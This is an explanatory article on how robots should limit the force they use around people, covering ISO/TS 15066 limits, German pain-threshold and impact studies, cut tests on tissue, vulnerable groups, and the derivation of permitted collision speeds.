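# Robot fragility and human vulnerability: how a robot should calibrate the force it uses around people

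## Accidental, intended and coercive contact

Physical human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines touching people, by mistake or on purpose. Much of its safety work concerns force. A robot arm that presses bearings into a housing or moves a patient from a bed to a chair has to push hard enough to do the job, but the same push can crush a finger. Calibrating the force means finding out how much the human body can withstand, then building and controlling the robot so that it stays below that limit.

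A robot arm can be stiff, heavy and insensitive. Without force sensors, or some estimate of contact from the motor currents, the controller registers a hand in the arm's path only as a small position error, which an ordinary position controller corrects by pushing harder. People are soft by comparison, and some are more easily injured than others. A knock that is trivial to a young mechanic may break the wrist of someone with osteoporosis. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, consider a more extreme case, a robot working near the head or airway of a premature infant, where a designer would need evidence specific to that vulnerability.

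Accident records give a partial idea of what goes wrong. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported injuries to operators in robot-related tasks in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 355 were in manufacturing, so the figures give little idea of the risk in a home or a hospital. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites data from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, showing that severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common in incidents with stationary robots, and that pinching or pinning is among the most frequent causes.

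### Why the robot is touching someone

Accidental contact is contact that nobody wanted, as when a worker reaches for a dropped screw and the robot's arm swings into her forearm. It benefits no one, so the force should be as low as possible, and ideally zero. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, accepts in its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that collisions can happen even when people use a collaborative system exactly as its makers intended. *Tangles* (2025), a paper on collisions between people and robots, quotes a survey of the field for a rule that follows from this: no unwanted contact should happen, and where a task needs contact or nobody can practically prevent it, the force has to stay below the thresholds for discomfort or injury.

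With intended contact, the force is part of the job. A robot that lifts a patient too weakly drops him, and one that tugs too gently at a sleeve leaves it stuck at the elbow. The designer must therefore keep the force above a minimum as well as below a maximum, and the range between them is sometimes narrow. Extra caution does not help much. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot that can only avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that working with it becomes impossible.

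The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) faced the same difficulty when it drafted general limits for contact with moving machinery. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* (2025) caps the force of sustained pressing but exempts lifting from the cap. The machine may use whatever force the lift requires and can apply it progressively. The draft classifies lifting as sliding contact, for which the limits concern shear stress, the sideways drag on the skin. ISO has not published the draft, which had gone back to committee by February 2026.

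In coercive contact the robot uses force on a person who resists, for instance by holding the arm of somebody who is hitting a nurse. When a robot helps a willing patient stand up, the patient moves with it, and the designer can estimate the force beforehand from body weight. A person who struggles adds their own strength to the load on their joints, and the force used to hold them may exceed any limit a designer would accept for a collision. How much force is permitted is a legal question that depends chiefly on whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the harm risked is proportionate to the threat.

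Industrial safety rules do not cover coercive contact. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the technical specification cited as ISO/TS 15066, requires whoever installs a robot to consider intended contact and reasonably foreseeable unintended contact with an operator. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), cited as ISO 10218-2, is the current standard for industrial robot installations and excludes law enforcement, medical use and healthcare.

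A robot can pass from one of these situations to another within a second. A patient with dementia may accept a lift and then start to fight it, which turns a helpful grip into a restraint. During the same lift, the robot's elbow may hit a carer standing behind it. A force reading does not distinguish these cases, since 50 N on a forearm could come from a collision or a steadying hand. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) lists four things the robot has to work out: whether contact has occurred, whether it was intentional, where on the robot's body it happened, and whether it involved a human, a soft object or a hard one. Correct answers to all four would still not show whether the person consents.

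### Force, pressure, energy, stiffness and effective mass

Force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons (N). A small apple resting on a hand presses down with about 1 N.

Pressure is force divided by the area that carries it. A drawing pin shows the difference, because thumb and wall receive the same force, but the thumb gets it through a broad head and the wall through a point. The effect is large enough to decide whether a robot is dangerous. Take a push of 140 N, roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, and let it reach the hand in two ways:

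- Through a padded surface that covers 10 cm² of the palm, the pressure is 140 ÷ 10 = 14 N/cm².
- Through the edge of a metal bracket that touches 0.1 cm² of skin, a strip one centimetre long and one millimetre wide, it is 140 ÷ 0.1 = 1,400 N/cm².

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reviews the reasoning behind the ISO limits. It contrasts a foam ball, which presses with less than 50 N/cm² and causes dull pain or none, with a needle, which exceeds 1,000 N/cm² and causes sharp pain. The comparison is only an illustration, but at the same force of 140 N, the palm's pressure is well below the foam ball's and the edge's is above the needle's.

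However, a force can be unsafe even when the pressure is low. A wide cushion can protect the skin but still squeeze the chest, and ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for force and pressure.

A weak robot can still be unsafe. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether an application is acceptable if the robot is feeble but its job is to handle a knife. The arm's strength hardly matters if the blade is what touches the person. Nelson Shea's slides on ISO/TS 15066 therefore define collaborative operation by the task and the space, not by the robot alone.

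Kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is half an object's mass times the square of its speed. A shopping trolley rolling twice as fast therefore hits a shin with four times the energy.

Stiffness is the force it takes to compress something by a given distance. A table top is much stiffer than a mattress, and parts of the body differ too. *ISO/TS 15066* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022), a study of how readers interpret the specification of the same name, uses the specification's values of 75 N per millimetre for the hand and 35 N per millimetre for the back. A stiffer part stops the robot over a shorter distance, so the same energy produces a higher peak force.

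Effective mass is the share of a robot's or a body's mass that takes part in a collision at a given point and in a given direction. A heavy door, for example, feels light to someone pushing at the handle and much heavier to someone pushing near the hinge. The effective mass of a robot arm or a person also varies with posture. Zanella and colleagues give the mass of an average man's forearm as about 1.4 kg, while ISO/TS 15066 assigns it an effective mass of 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, the figures are 9.8 kg and 75 kg, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil and nearly the whole body's mass takes part in the collision.

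### Bumped, pushed or trapped

How much a collision hurts depends heavily on whether the body part can move away. Transient contact, such as a bump on the shoulder in a corridor, is a brief impact (under half a second in ISO/TS 15066) after which the body part can recoil. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained pressing or squeezing, such as leaning on someone in a crowded train. In clamped contact, the body part is trapped, like a finger in a closing drawer.

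Tissue absorbs less energy in a collision when the body part is free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them that represents the tissue. In their example, a robot with an effective mass of 3 kg moves at 1 m/s into a 1 kg body part. The tissue is most compressed when the robot and the body part are both moving at 0.75 m/s. By then, 1.125 of the robot's original 1.5 joules of kinetic energy remain as motion, and the other 0.375 joules have gone into the tissue. If the body part is against a steel table, it cannot speed up, so all 1.5 joules go into the tissue, four times as much. The force in a simple spring grows with the square root of the energy, so the peak force doubles, and the motors may keep pushing afterward.

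The specification is less consistent than these definitions suggest. It first defines quasi-static contact by the possibility of clamping and transient contact by the freedom to recoil, but Kirschner and colleagues found that it later adds duration, long for quasi-static contact and short for transient contact. If a robot hits a hand resting on a table and springs back at once, the contact fits neither category clearly. It is quasi-static in that the hand cannot recoil, but brief enough to be transient. This case is common, because most collaborative robots now detect a collision and retreat. A guide published by the TÜV Austria Group, which Kirschner and colleagues quote, lets a reader count such a blow as transient and apply the higher limit. They prefer to ask separately whether the body part can move and which phase of the impact is under way. That seems right, since a quick retreat shortens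 the squeeze but comes too late to reduce the first peak in force.

The duration of contact matters more when the edge is sharp. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a sharp edge that briefly touches a trapped body part may only graze it, but one that keeps pressing is likely to cause a cut or stab wound.

### Pain and injury

The pain threshold is the force or pressure at which a person first reports pain, and the injury threshold is the level at which tissue is damaged. If someone presses a pen cap into their forearm until it hurts, and the dent fades within minutes, the pressure has exceeded the pain threshold but not the injury threshold.

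ISO/TS 15066 uses pain as its threshold. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, from the American automation trade association A3, says that where people and robots may touch, incidental contact should cause neither pain nor injury. Pain normally begins before mild injury, so using it as the threshold leaves a safety margin. Pain is also easier to test than injury, because researchers can press on a volunteer until she tells them to stop. Zanella and colleagues explain that most injury thresholds come from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor guides to the first slight damage in living tissue. However, injury data vary less from person to person than reports of pain.

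Pain is a sensible limit on the force of accidental contact, but the lower the limit, the slower the robot must move. ISO's unpublished draft on machinery would relax this limit slightly. It allows painless contact any number of times, and harder contact, with some risk of a minor bruise, at most once a day for the same person. The draft covers only adults and excludes sharp surfaces and contact above the shoulders.

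The pain threshold suits intended and coercive contact less well than accidental contact. A patient with a broken rib may feel pain no matter who lifts him, and a rule against causing any pain would leave him in bed. A person who fights a restraint can cause himself pain by pulling against a grip that isn't tightening. Tissue damage remains a concern in both cases, but the absence of pain can't be the test of whether the force is acceptable.

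### Four ways to share a workspace

ISO lists four methods of collaborative operation in ISO/TS 15066, and an installation may combine them.

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts before a person enters the shared space and the safety system checks that it stays still while they are there.
- In hand guiding, an operator steers the arm directly through a hand-operated device.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person and the robot slows or stops as they come near, so that a moving robot does not touch them.
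- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person while moving, and the designer bounds beforehand how hard that contact can be.

Only power and force limiting bounds the force of a collision. A monitored stop and separation monitoring both work by keeping a moving robot away from people. If a scanner misses somebody, or he lunges faster than the designer assumed, neither method limits the force of the blow. Hand guiding involves contact, but only through the operator's grip on the device, and it does not limit the force if the back of the arm swings into a colleague. Designers using power and force limiting assume that a collision will occur and calculate a speed at which the body can tolerate it.

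That protection reduces productivity. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) expect separation monitoring or physical separation to remain the better choice for many fast applications. Their comparison of the old and new standards also notes a change in terminology. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066 and defines "monitored standstill" as a safety function. The compliance firm IBF Solutions now lists three types of collaboration: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

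All of this applies to workplaces. The 2025 edition does not cover places where the public or non-working adults have access, according to ISO (2025), and its companion standard for the robots themselves excludes equipment for lifting or transporting people, as Hartmann and colleagues note. According to the 2016 specification, however, its principles can be useful in other areas of robotics. The designer of a care robot can therefore borrow the four methods, but will need other evidence about the bodies the robot will touch.

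## How much force a human body can take

Most of the limits designers apply to contact between robots and people come from research in Germany. Some are based on a search of the medical literature for injuries, and others on an experiment in which a machine pressed on volunteers until it began to hurt.

### The German recommendations and the Mainz pain study

Germany's accident insurers published limits for collaborative robots in the BG/BGIA recommendations in 2009 and revised them in 2011. According to DGUV, its research institute, IFA, searched publications and databases for injuries caused by external force and used them to derive provisional limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure. The recommendations were meant to prevent injury, not pain. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, quote the criterion, which does not rule out bruises: contact could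 strain the skin and the tissue under it, but it must not cause deep, bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton.

Muttray's group, at the University of Mainz, thought these limits could only be a rough guide, because little was known about what contact with a robot does to people. An earlier review by the group had found no systematic, standardised measurements of the force at which people begin to feel pain. DGUV paid for an experiment to make these measurements.

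Muttray and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. They worked with robotics experts to choose 29 places on the body that matter for safety at work, and pressed on each three times. The volunteer stood or sat in a support that held the body part still. A motorised algometer, a device for measuring pain thresholds, then pushed a square probe of about 1.9 cm² with rounded edges against the skin. The force rose by 5 N per second, or by 2 N per second at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck as a precaution. When the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, the volunteer pressed a button and the probe withdrew.

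The median pain threshold was 15 N at the chewing muscle and 58 N at the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand. Thresholds varied widely. Among the middle 80% of people, they ranged from 9 to 26 N at the chewing muscle and from 35 to 102 N at the fingertip. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than the others, and age made little difference within the range tested.

The probe also carried a thin film with 184 pressure sensors, because the researchers suspected that pain might depend on the peak pressure under the probe rather than the total force. An accident during preparations supported this idea. An earlier film creased under a round probe, and volunteers felt the creases as sharp points and reported pain at misleadingly low forces. With the final film, the median peak pressure at the onset of pain was 66 N/cm² at the chewing muscle and 185 N/cm² at the fingertip.

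Pressing to the pain threshold did very little damage. In 12,047 measurements, Muttray and colleagues found 16 slight bruises, on the pelvis, thighs or calves of ten people, and none appeared in the first round. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for squeezing a healthy person at the places they tested, but warned against simply applying it to people who are ill. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, women's breasts because of their sensitivity, and the feet because workers near robots wear safety shoes.

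### The limits in ISO/TS 15066

ISO drew on both projects. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) attributes the pressure limits for quasi-static contact to the Mainz project. The force limits follow the older recommendations, which Zanella and colleagues associate with a low risk of minor injury. Only the pressure limits are pain limits, although people often describe the whole list that way.

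The values for four parts of the body are:

| Body region | Pressure, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Force, quasi-static (N) | Force, transient (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | no value |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |

The pressure limit for a body region is a range if the specification lists several places in that region. For instance, the limit is 120 N/cm² for the breastbone and 170 N/cm² for the chest muscle beside it.

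A designer has to respect both the pressure limit and the force limit. Behrens and Pliske describe the permitted force as a line that rises with contact area until it reaches the force limit, then stays flat. On the rising part, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. At the breastbone, where the limits are 120 N/cm² and 140 N, the line flattens at about 1.2 cm². A bolt head that touches 0.5 cm² may therefore press with up to 60 N. A 10 cm² pad may press with up to 140 N, although the pressure limit alone would allow 1,200 N.

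The last column of the table gives the limits for transient contact. ISO/TS 15066 sets these at twice the quasi-static limits because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The specification gives no transient limit for the skull, forehead or face, and designers are supposed to keep the robot away from them wherever practicable.

According to Behrens and Pliske, ISO/TS 15066 sets these limits at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three in four volunteers would already have felt pain at the limit. In the Mainz figures for the fingertip of the weaker hand, the median volunteer felt pain at 185 N/cm², but the limit is 270 N/cm². These numbers don't support A3's summary of the specification, which says that incidental contact should cause no pain.

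The limits have not changed since 2016. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO moved them unaltered into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. In June 2025, ISO marked the old specification for revision. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the successor as ISO/AWI 15066-1, begun on 23 June 2025. AWI stands for "approved work item", which means a committee has agreed to write the document but has not yet circulated a draft for comment. The new title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", which is broader than collaborative robots.

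### How much more a body tolerates in a brief impact

When ISO published the doubling rule, nobody had tested it across the body. The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, did so in three studies between 2015 and 2019 with doctors from the city's university. Behrens and Pliske used the same model of algometer as the Mainz researchers for slow pressing and built a pendulum for impacts. The pendulum weighed about 6 or 16 kg and struck at up to 1.25 m/s. After each swing, the supervisor released it from slightly higher, until the volunteer said "stop" at the first slight pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not see or hear the blow coming and tense their muscles.

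The researchers used two probes. One was a small aluminium block with rounded edges, which they call semi-sharp, and the other was a larger, blunt one made of soft foam. With the blunt probe, the third quartiles at four places were:

| Body location | Quasi-static force (N) | Transient force (N) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Breastbone | 90 | 110 | 1.2 |
| Abdominal muscle | 60 | 80 | 1.3 |
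| Palm, dominant hand | 190 | 480 | 2.5 |

The ratio ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the end joint of the index finger, and was below two at 17 of the 28 places measured on the body. Doubling is therefore about right for the hand but too high for most of the head and trunk.

This matters most for the trunk. ISO/TS 15066 permits a brief impact of 280 N on the chest, but the highest pain threshold that Behrens and Pliske recorded at the breastbone was about 240 N. For the abdomen, the specification permits 220 N, and their highest value was about 183 N. A robot could therefore stay within these limits and still hurt everyone it hit. It would not necessarily injure them, because the force limits come from injury data. Contact over a broader area than the foam probe's might also hurt less. On the palm, ISO's limit of 280 N is well below the measured threshold of 480 N.

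Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz test on a control group of 11 people to check that the two German groups' methods matched. The forces at the onset of pain agreed fairly well, but the pressures did not. Behrens and Pliske's third-quartile pressure for the palm of the dominant hand was about 70 N/cm², while ISO's limit, taken from Mainz, is 260 N/cm². For the chewing muscle, it was about 30 N/cm², compared with a limit of 110 N/cm². Behrens and Pliske believe the Mainz figures are too high and recommend replacing them.

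The control group was small, but there are good reasons to take the complaint seriously. Behrens and Pliske cite a 2019 South Korean study with results close to their own. The Mainz pressures are also hard to reconcile with the impact tests. Together they imply that people tolerate less pressure in a quick blow than in a slow squeeze at 18 of the 28 places, whereas the measured forces show the opposite everywhere. The cause may be how the pressures were calculated. The sensor film did not reach the corners of the probe, so the Mainz researchers estimated the pressure there from neighbouring sensors, after multiplying some readings near the curved edge by as much as 3.88. The Magdeburg researchers filled the same gaps by a different method. Total force needs no such correction, which would explain why the forces agree better.

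Until another group settles the matter, the lower pressures are the safer choice for any part with a narrow or rounded edge. Neither set covers blades or points. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* restricts the Mainz pressures to cases where a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body.

The neck was the one place the Magdeburg doctors refused to test, because nerves that control vital functions run close to its muscles and a blow there might make a volunteer faint and fall. Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck's limits by multiplying those of the chewing muscle by 1.1, because the two had shown similar thresholds in Mainz.

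### Head injuries and heavy robots

A different line of research began with injury and borrowed its methods from car crash tests. Its best-known measure, the Head Injury Criterion, estimates the risk to the head from how sharply it accelerates. Engineers record the acceleration in multiples of gravity (g) and look for the short interval that gives the highest value of

duration in seconds × (average acceleration in g)^2.5

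A head that accelerates at an average of 50 g for a hundredth of a second scores about 177 on the Head Injury Criterion. At 100 g for the same time, the score is 1,000. The formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so violent jolts count for much more than gentle ones. Crash-test rules commonly set the critical value between 700 and 1,000.

*Safe Robots* (2007) describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used the criterion. DLR engineers drove robots weighing between 15 and 2,500 kg into a mechanical model of a human head. Heavier robots did more harm up to a certain mass, beyond which severity depended only on speed.

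The model of two masses joined by a spring explains why. A head weighs about 4.5 kg, so even a 15 kg robot is more than three times as heavy. At the moment of greatest compression, the head and the robot are both moving at about three quarters of the robot's original speed. With a 2,500 kg robot, they are moving at nearly the full original speed, which is the limit however heavy the robot is. At the same impact speed, increasing the robot's mass from 15 to 2,500 kg raises the energy that goes into the tissue by about 30 per cent and the peak force by about 14 per cent, whereas doubling the speed would double the peak force.

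None of the robots reached the critical values of the Head Injury Criterion, because robots move much more slowly than cars in a crash test. DLR concluded that the criterion is the wrong measure for robotics, not that the robots were harmless. The criterion is based only on head acceleration, so it would not register a cut to the scalp or a crushed hand. DLR had better evidence that its own lightweight arm posed a low risk. It tested the arm on dummies at the crash centre of the German automobile club ADAC, then let it strike people on the head, chest, shoulder and abdomen at speeds of up to 2.5 m/s.

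All this assumes that the head is free to move. If it is against a wall, the potential harm keeps increasing with the robot's mass. At 1 m/s, the tissue may have to absorb 7.5 joules (J) from a 15 kg robot and 1,250 J from a 2,500 kg robot. Large robots also need more distance to brake, so they are more likely to pin someone. DLR therefore concluded that clamping injuries deserve the most attention, especially with larger robots.

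A light arm can also be dangerous in this way. DLR demonstrated this with its lightweight robot, which pressed slowly on a clamped head while its elbow flipped from pointing up to pointing down. Partway through the flip, the arm is nearly straight. In this posture, called a singularity, modest motor torques can produce a very large force along the arm's length. A person bracing a door with a locked elbow uses the same effect. DLR warned that the force could easily break bones and used collision detection to reduce the danger.

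### Cuts from edges and sheet metal

Neither the pain studies nor the head tests help with a robot that carries a metal sheet or an unfinished casting. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap for the hand in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. They measured energy because a controller can limit it directly, without predicting the force and contact area of every possible collision.

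The test rig had two pendulums. One carried part of a pig's front foot, with the dew claws representing fingers and the middle of the foot representing the back of a hand. Added weights made this pendulum recoil like a human forearm (2.6 kg) or a whole arm (6.4 kg). The other pendulum represented the robot, with an effective mass between about 1.4 and 9.5 kg, and struck at 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s. It carried one of three aluminium shapes: a right-angled wedge, an unsmoothed right-angled edge, or a sheet 1.6 mm thick. The shape hit the foot at 45° or 70° and slid along it, as a tool might when it catches a passing hand.

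After each of 1,080 impacts, the researchers examined the skin, and cut into the tissue if they suspected deeper damage. They sorted injuries into five classes:

- S0: no visible injury, apart from marks or pain that fade.
- S1: a minor injury that heals and needs first aid, such as a skin cut.
- S2: an injury that heals but needs a doctor, such as a broken bone or a damaged tendon.
- S3: an irreversible injury, such as the loss of a finger.
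- S4: a fatal injury.

No injuries of class S3 or S4 were expected at these energies. Skin imprints were the most common result, with 409 cases, but there were also 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. The steeper angle caused 80 of the cuts and the shallower angle 27. The lowest energy at which the skin opened was 0.78 J for the edge, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge.

A robot with an effective mass of 2 kg at the point of contact, moving at 1 m/s (no faster than a brisk walk), has a kinetic energy of ½ × 2 × 1², or 1 J. For a glancing contact, that is well below the threshold for the wedge, just below the threshold for the sheet and above the threshold for the edge. Whether a given arm is acceptable at a given speed could therefore depend on the tool it carries.

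Kirschner and colleagues compared their results with earlier tests on pig feet and found that a glancing contact allows more than twice the energy of a perpendicular one. That puts the perpendicular thresholds below about 0.39 J for the edge, 0.55 J for the sheet and 1.34 J for the wedge. The robot carrying 1 J exceeds the first two and may exceed the third. Because the angle of an accidental collision can't be controlled, Kirschner and colleagues recommend using the perpendicular values for the hand.

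The 0.78 J figure for the edge is especially weak because it mostly reflects where the testing began. The lightest pendulum with the edge attached carried about 0.7 J at the lowest speed, and a few cuts occurred even at the mildest settings, so the experiment included no energy at which the edge was clearly harmless. Kirschner and colleagues ask for more experiments at lower energies. They also warn that their thresholds do not rule out injury completely and apply only when the contact surface is similar to the one they tested.

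Energy is also a poor predictor of whether a single impact will cause an injury. At 70°, half of the impacts that left the skin intact had more than 4.71 J, while a quarter of those that caused an S1 injury had less than 3.89 J. The shape of the tool, the angle and the exact spot all affect the outcome, and the study tested only three shapes and two angles.

Pig skin is between 1 and 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. Kirschner and colleagues consider pig tissue robust and expect that human thresholds will not be higher, so their values are upper limits for humans rather than cautious estimates. The pig feet had also been frozen and thawed. Dead tissue does not bruise or swell, so an impact in class S0 might still have left a living person with a sore, bruised hand.

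### Whether pain is the right limit

Pain is a cautious limit on injury when a rounded probe presses slowly, and the 16 slight bruises in Mainz are good evidence of that. Some people in the field considered it too cautious. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the objection that the onset of pain is an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict force and pressure. Fraunhofer IFF nevertheless went on to stop every test at the first slight pain, and three years later Behrens and Pliske proposed limits on that basis.

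DGUV bases the permitted strain on either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning a swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk in a particular workplace. This seems reasonable for a factory. A bruise once in several years is more acceptable than one every day, and the employer knows who works near the robot and how often they are likely to be hit.

The larger difficulty is that pain depends on the person reporting it. When Behrens and Pliske pressed the blunt probe slowly into the palm of the weaker hand, one volunteer reported pain at about 6 N and another reported none until 525 N. Differences in tissue may explain some of that range, but some probably comes from how people interpret the word "pain". The studies also differ on whether occupation affects the threshold. Metalworkers had higher thresholds in Mainz, but Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference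 between industrial workers and others. In the pendulum tests, each volunteer received a series of blows, and Behrens and Pliske could not rule out that earlier blows affected later ones.

A single limit for everyone does not account for these differences. Men had higher pain thresholds than women in the Mainz study, so a limit set at the third quartile of a mixed group will tend to expose more women than men to pain. A limit set at the tenth percentile would protect nine people in ten from pain. At the fingertip, that limit would be 35 N with the Mainz probe, compared with a median threshold of 58 N, and the robot would have to work more slowly.

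### Children, older people and people who are ill

These studies leave out the people most likely to need a care robot. The Mainz volunteers were healthy and no older than 66. In Magdeburg, Behrens and Pliske rejected anyone beyond working age, and doctors excluded people with conditions that might put them at risk or distort the results. Newer work on impacts has also tested young, fit people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* measured pain at two places on the body in 37 adults aged 19 to 32.

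The Mainz finding that age has little effect applies to the force at which people feel pain, so it is not a reliable guide to the force that injures them. With age, skin becomes thinner and often tears more easily, and osteoporosis weakens bone. An 80-year-old might report pain at the same force as a 40-year-old but be injured by much less force.

In a frail person, the margin between pain and injury may be small, or injury may come first. This undermines the main argument for using pain as the limit, which depends on that margin. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing while their skin breaks. A person with severe dementia may feel pain but be unable to report it.

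The evidence for children is even more indirect. Kirschner and colleagues observe that data from serious car accidents mainly concern the head, neck and chest. The work they cite on children, by Fujikawa and colleagues in 2013, used car accident data to estimate injuries from collisions with mobile robots. Such data may help predict serious injuries, but they are of little use for estimating the force that would bruise a toddler's arm.

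A child's height causes a separate problem. An arm that moves at the level of an adult's abdomen may be level with a small child's face. The designer would have used the abdomen's limit of 220 N for a brief impact, but the robot would hit the child's face, for which ISO/TS 15066 gives no brief-impact limit.

None of these studies supports a formula for converting an adult's limit into one for a child or a frail patient. Dividing the adult figure by two or three might be prudent, but it would be a guess. The lower end of the Mainz results is a somewhat better starting point than the third quartile, though it still comes from healthy adults. For anyone else, the designer needs measurements or clinical evidence from the relevant group, and should prevent unintended contact where none exists.

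## From a force limit to a permitted speed

A robot's controller can set the robot's speed in advance but not the force of a collision, which depends partly on the person. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts each force limit into a maximum speed, with the same model of two masses and a spring used earlier to explain why a trapped body part absorbs more energy than a free one.

### Two masses and a spring

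A robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part with effective mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit as follows.

1. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed. At that moment the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, because the tissue would still be compressing if the robot were faster. The collision does not change their total momentum, so the shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
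2. The robot began with a kinetic energy of ½·m_R·v². Some of this remains as the motion of the two masses at their shared speed, and the rest has gone into the tissue. The difference is ½·μ·v², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. A spring under a force F stores an energy of F² / 2k.
4. At the highest permitted speed, the force just reaches its limit, F_max. Setting ½·μ·v² equal to F_max² / 2k and solving for v gives

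v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either mass, and if one mass is much lighter than the other, μ is close to the lighter one.

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square roots of mass and stiffness. If one body part is four times as stiff as another and otherwise identical, the robot may hit it only half as fast. Zanella and colleagues misprint the last expression in their equation for v_max. It multiplies by the energy the tissue can take instead of the square root of twice that energy. They also describe the speed as inversely dependent on stiffness, which omits the square root in their formula.

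The formula has a reputation for being too cautious. Its caution comes chiefly from the estimate of the robot's mass, not from ISO's assumption of a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part stay together after the impact. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this assumption highly conservative. Within ISO's model, Zanella and colleagues are right to reply that it doesn't affect the peak force, because a rebound starts only after the tissue has reached its greatest compression.

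### A worked example

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts, carrying a gripper and a workpiece that together weigh 2 kg, therefore has an estimated effective mass of 12 kg.

For the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and a limit of 280 N for a brief impact. The reduced mass is 12 × 40 ÷ 52, or 9.2 kg, and the permitted speed is

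280 / √(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s

which is roughly half walking pace. For the hand, the effective mass is 0.6 kg, the stiffness is 75 N/mm and the limit is again 280 N. The reduced mass is now only 0.57 kg, and the permitted speed is 1.35 m/s.

The hand is three times as stiff as the chest, yet the robot is allowed to hit it at more than twice the speed, because the hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside. At 1.35 m/s the robot has 11 J of kinetic energy, of which about 0.5 J compresses the hand and another 0.5 J sets it moving. The robot keeps the remaining 10 J, so it continues at almost its original speed.

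The robot's mass therefore hardly matters when it hits a free hand. According to the formula, even a machine weighing several tonnes could do so at 1.32 m/s without exceeding the force limit. Zanella and colleagues warn that the energy the tissue does not absorb can cause further movement after the impact. With a 12 kg arm, that energy is 10 J, which does no harm if there is only air behind the hand but could injure it if there is a steel fixture.

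The limit applies to the relative speed of the robot and the person. If someone leans towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the robot may move towards them at no more than 0.28 m/s without exceeding the chest limit. If someone walks into a stationary arm at 1 m/s, the collision exceeds the limit, and no controller setting can prevent that.

A percentage error in the force limit produces the same percentage error in the permitted speed. Replacing ISO's 280 N limit with the 110 N that Behrens and Pliske measured at the breastbone would lower the permitted speed for the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s.

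### When the hand cannot recoil

Suppose that the same robot catches the hand against a table. The hand can't move away, so the model treats its mass as infinite, and the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 12 kg. The limit for sustained pressing is 140 N, which gives

140 / √(12 × 75,000) = 0.15 m/s

This is about a ninth of the speed for a free hand. The lower force limit accounts for a factor of two. The other factor, about 4.6, comes from the reduced mass, which rises 21-fold, from 0.57 to 12 kg. The permitted speed falls with the square root of that increase.

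A designer can easily miss the larger of these two factors. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 deals with clamping only by lowering the force limit, without changing the masses in the formula. A designer who enters 140 N but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg will calculate a permitted speed of 0.68 m/s, at which the model predicts a force of about 640 N on a trapped hand. The designer should use the clamped calculation wherever the arm could catch a hand against a table, a fixture or its own links.

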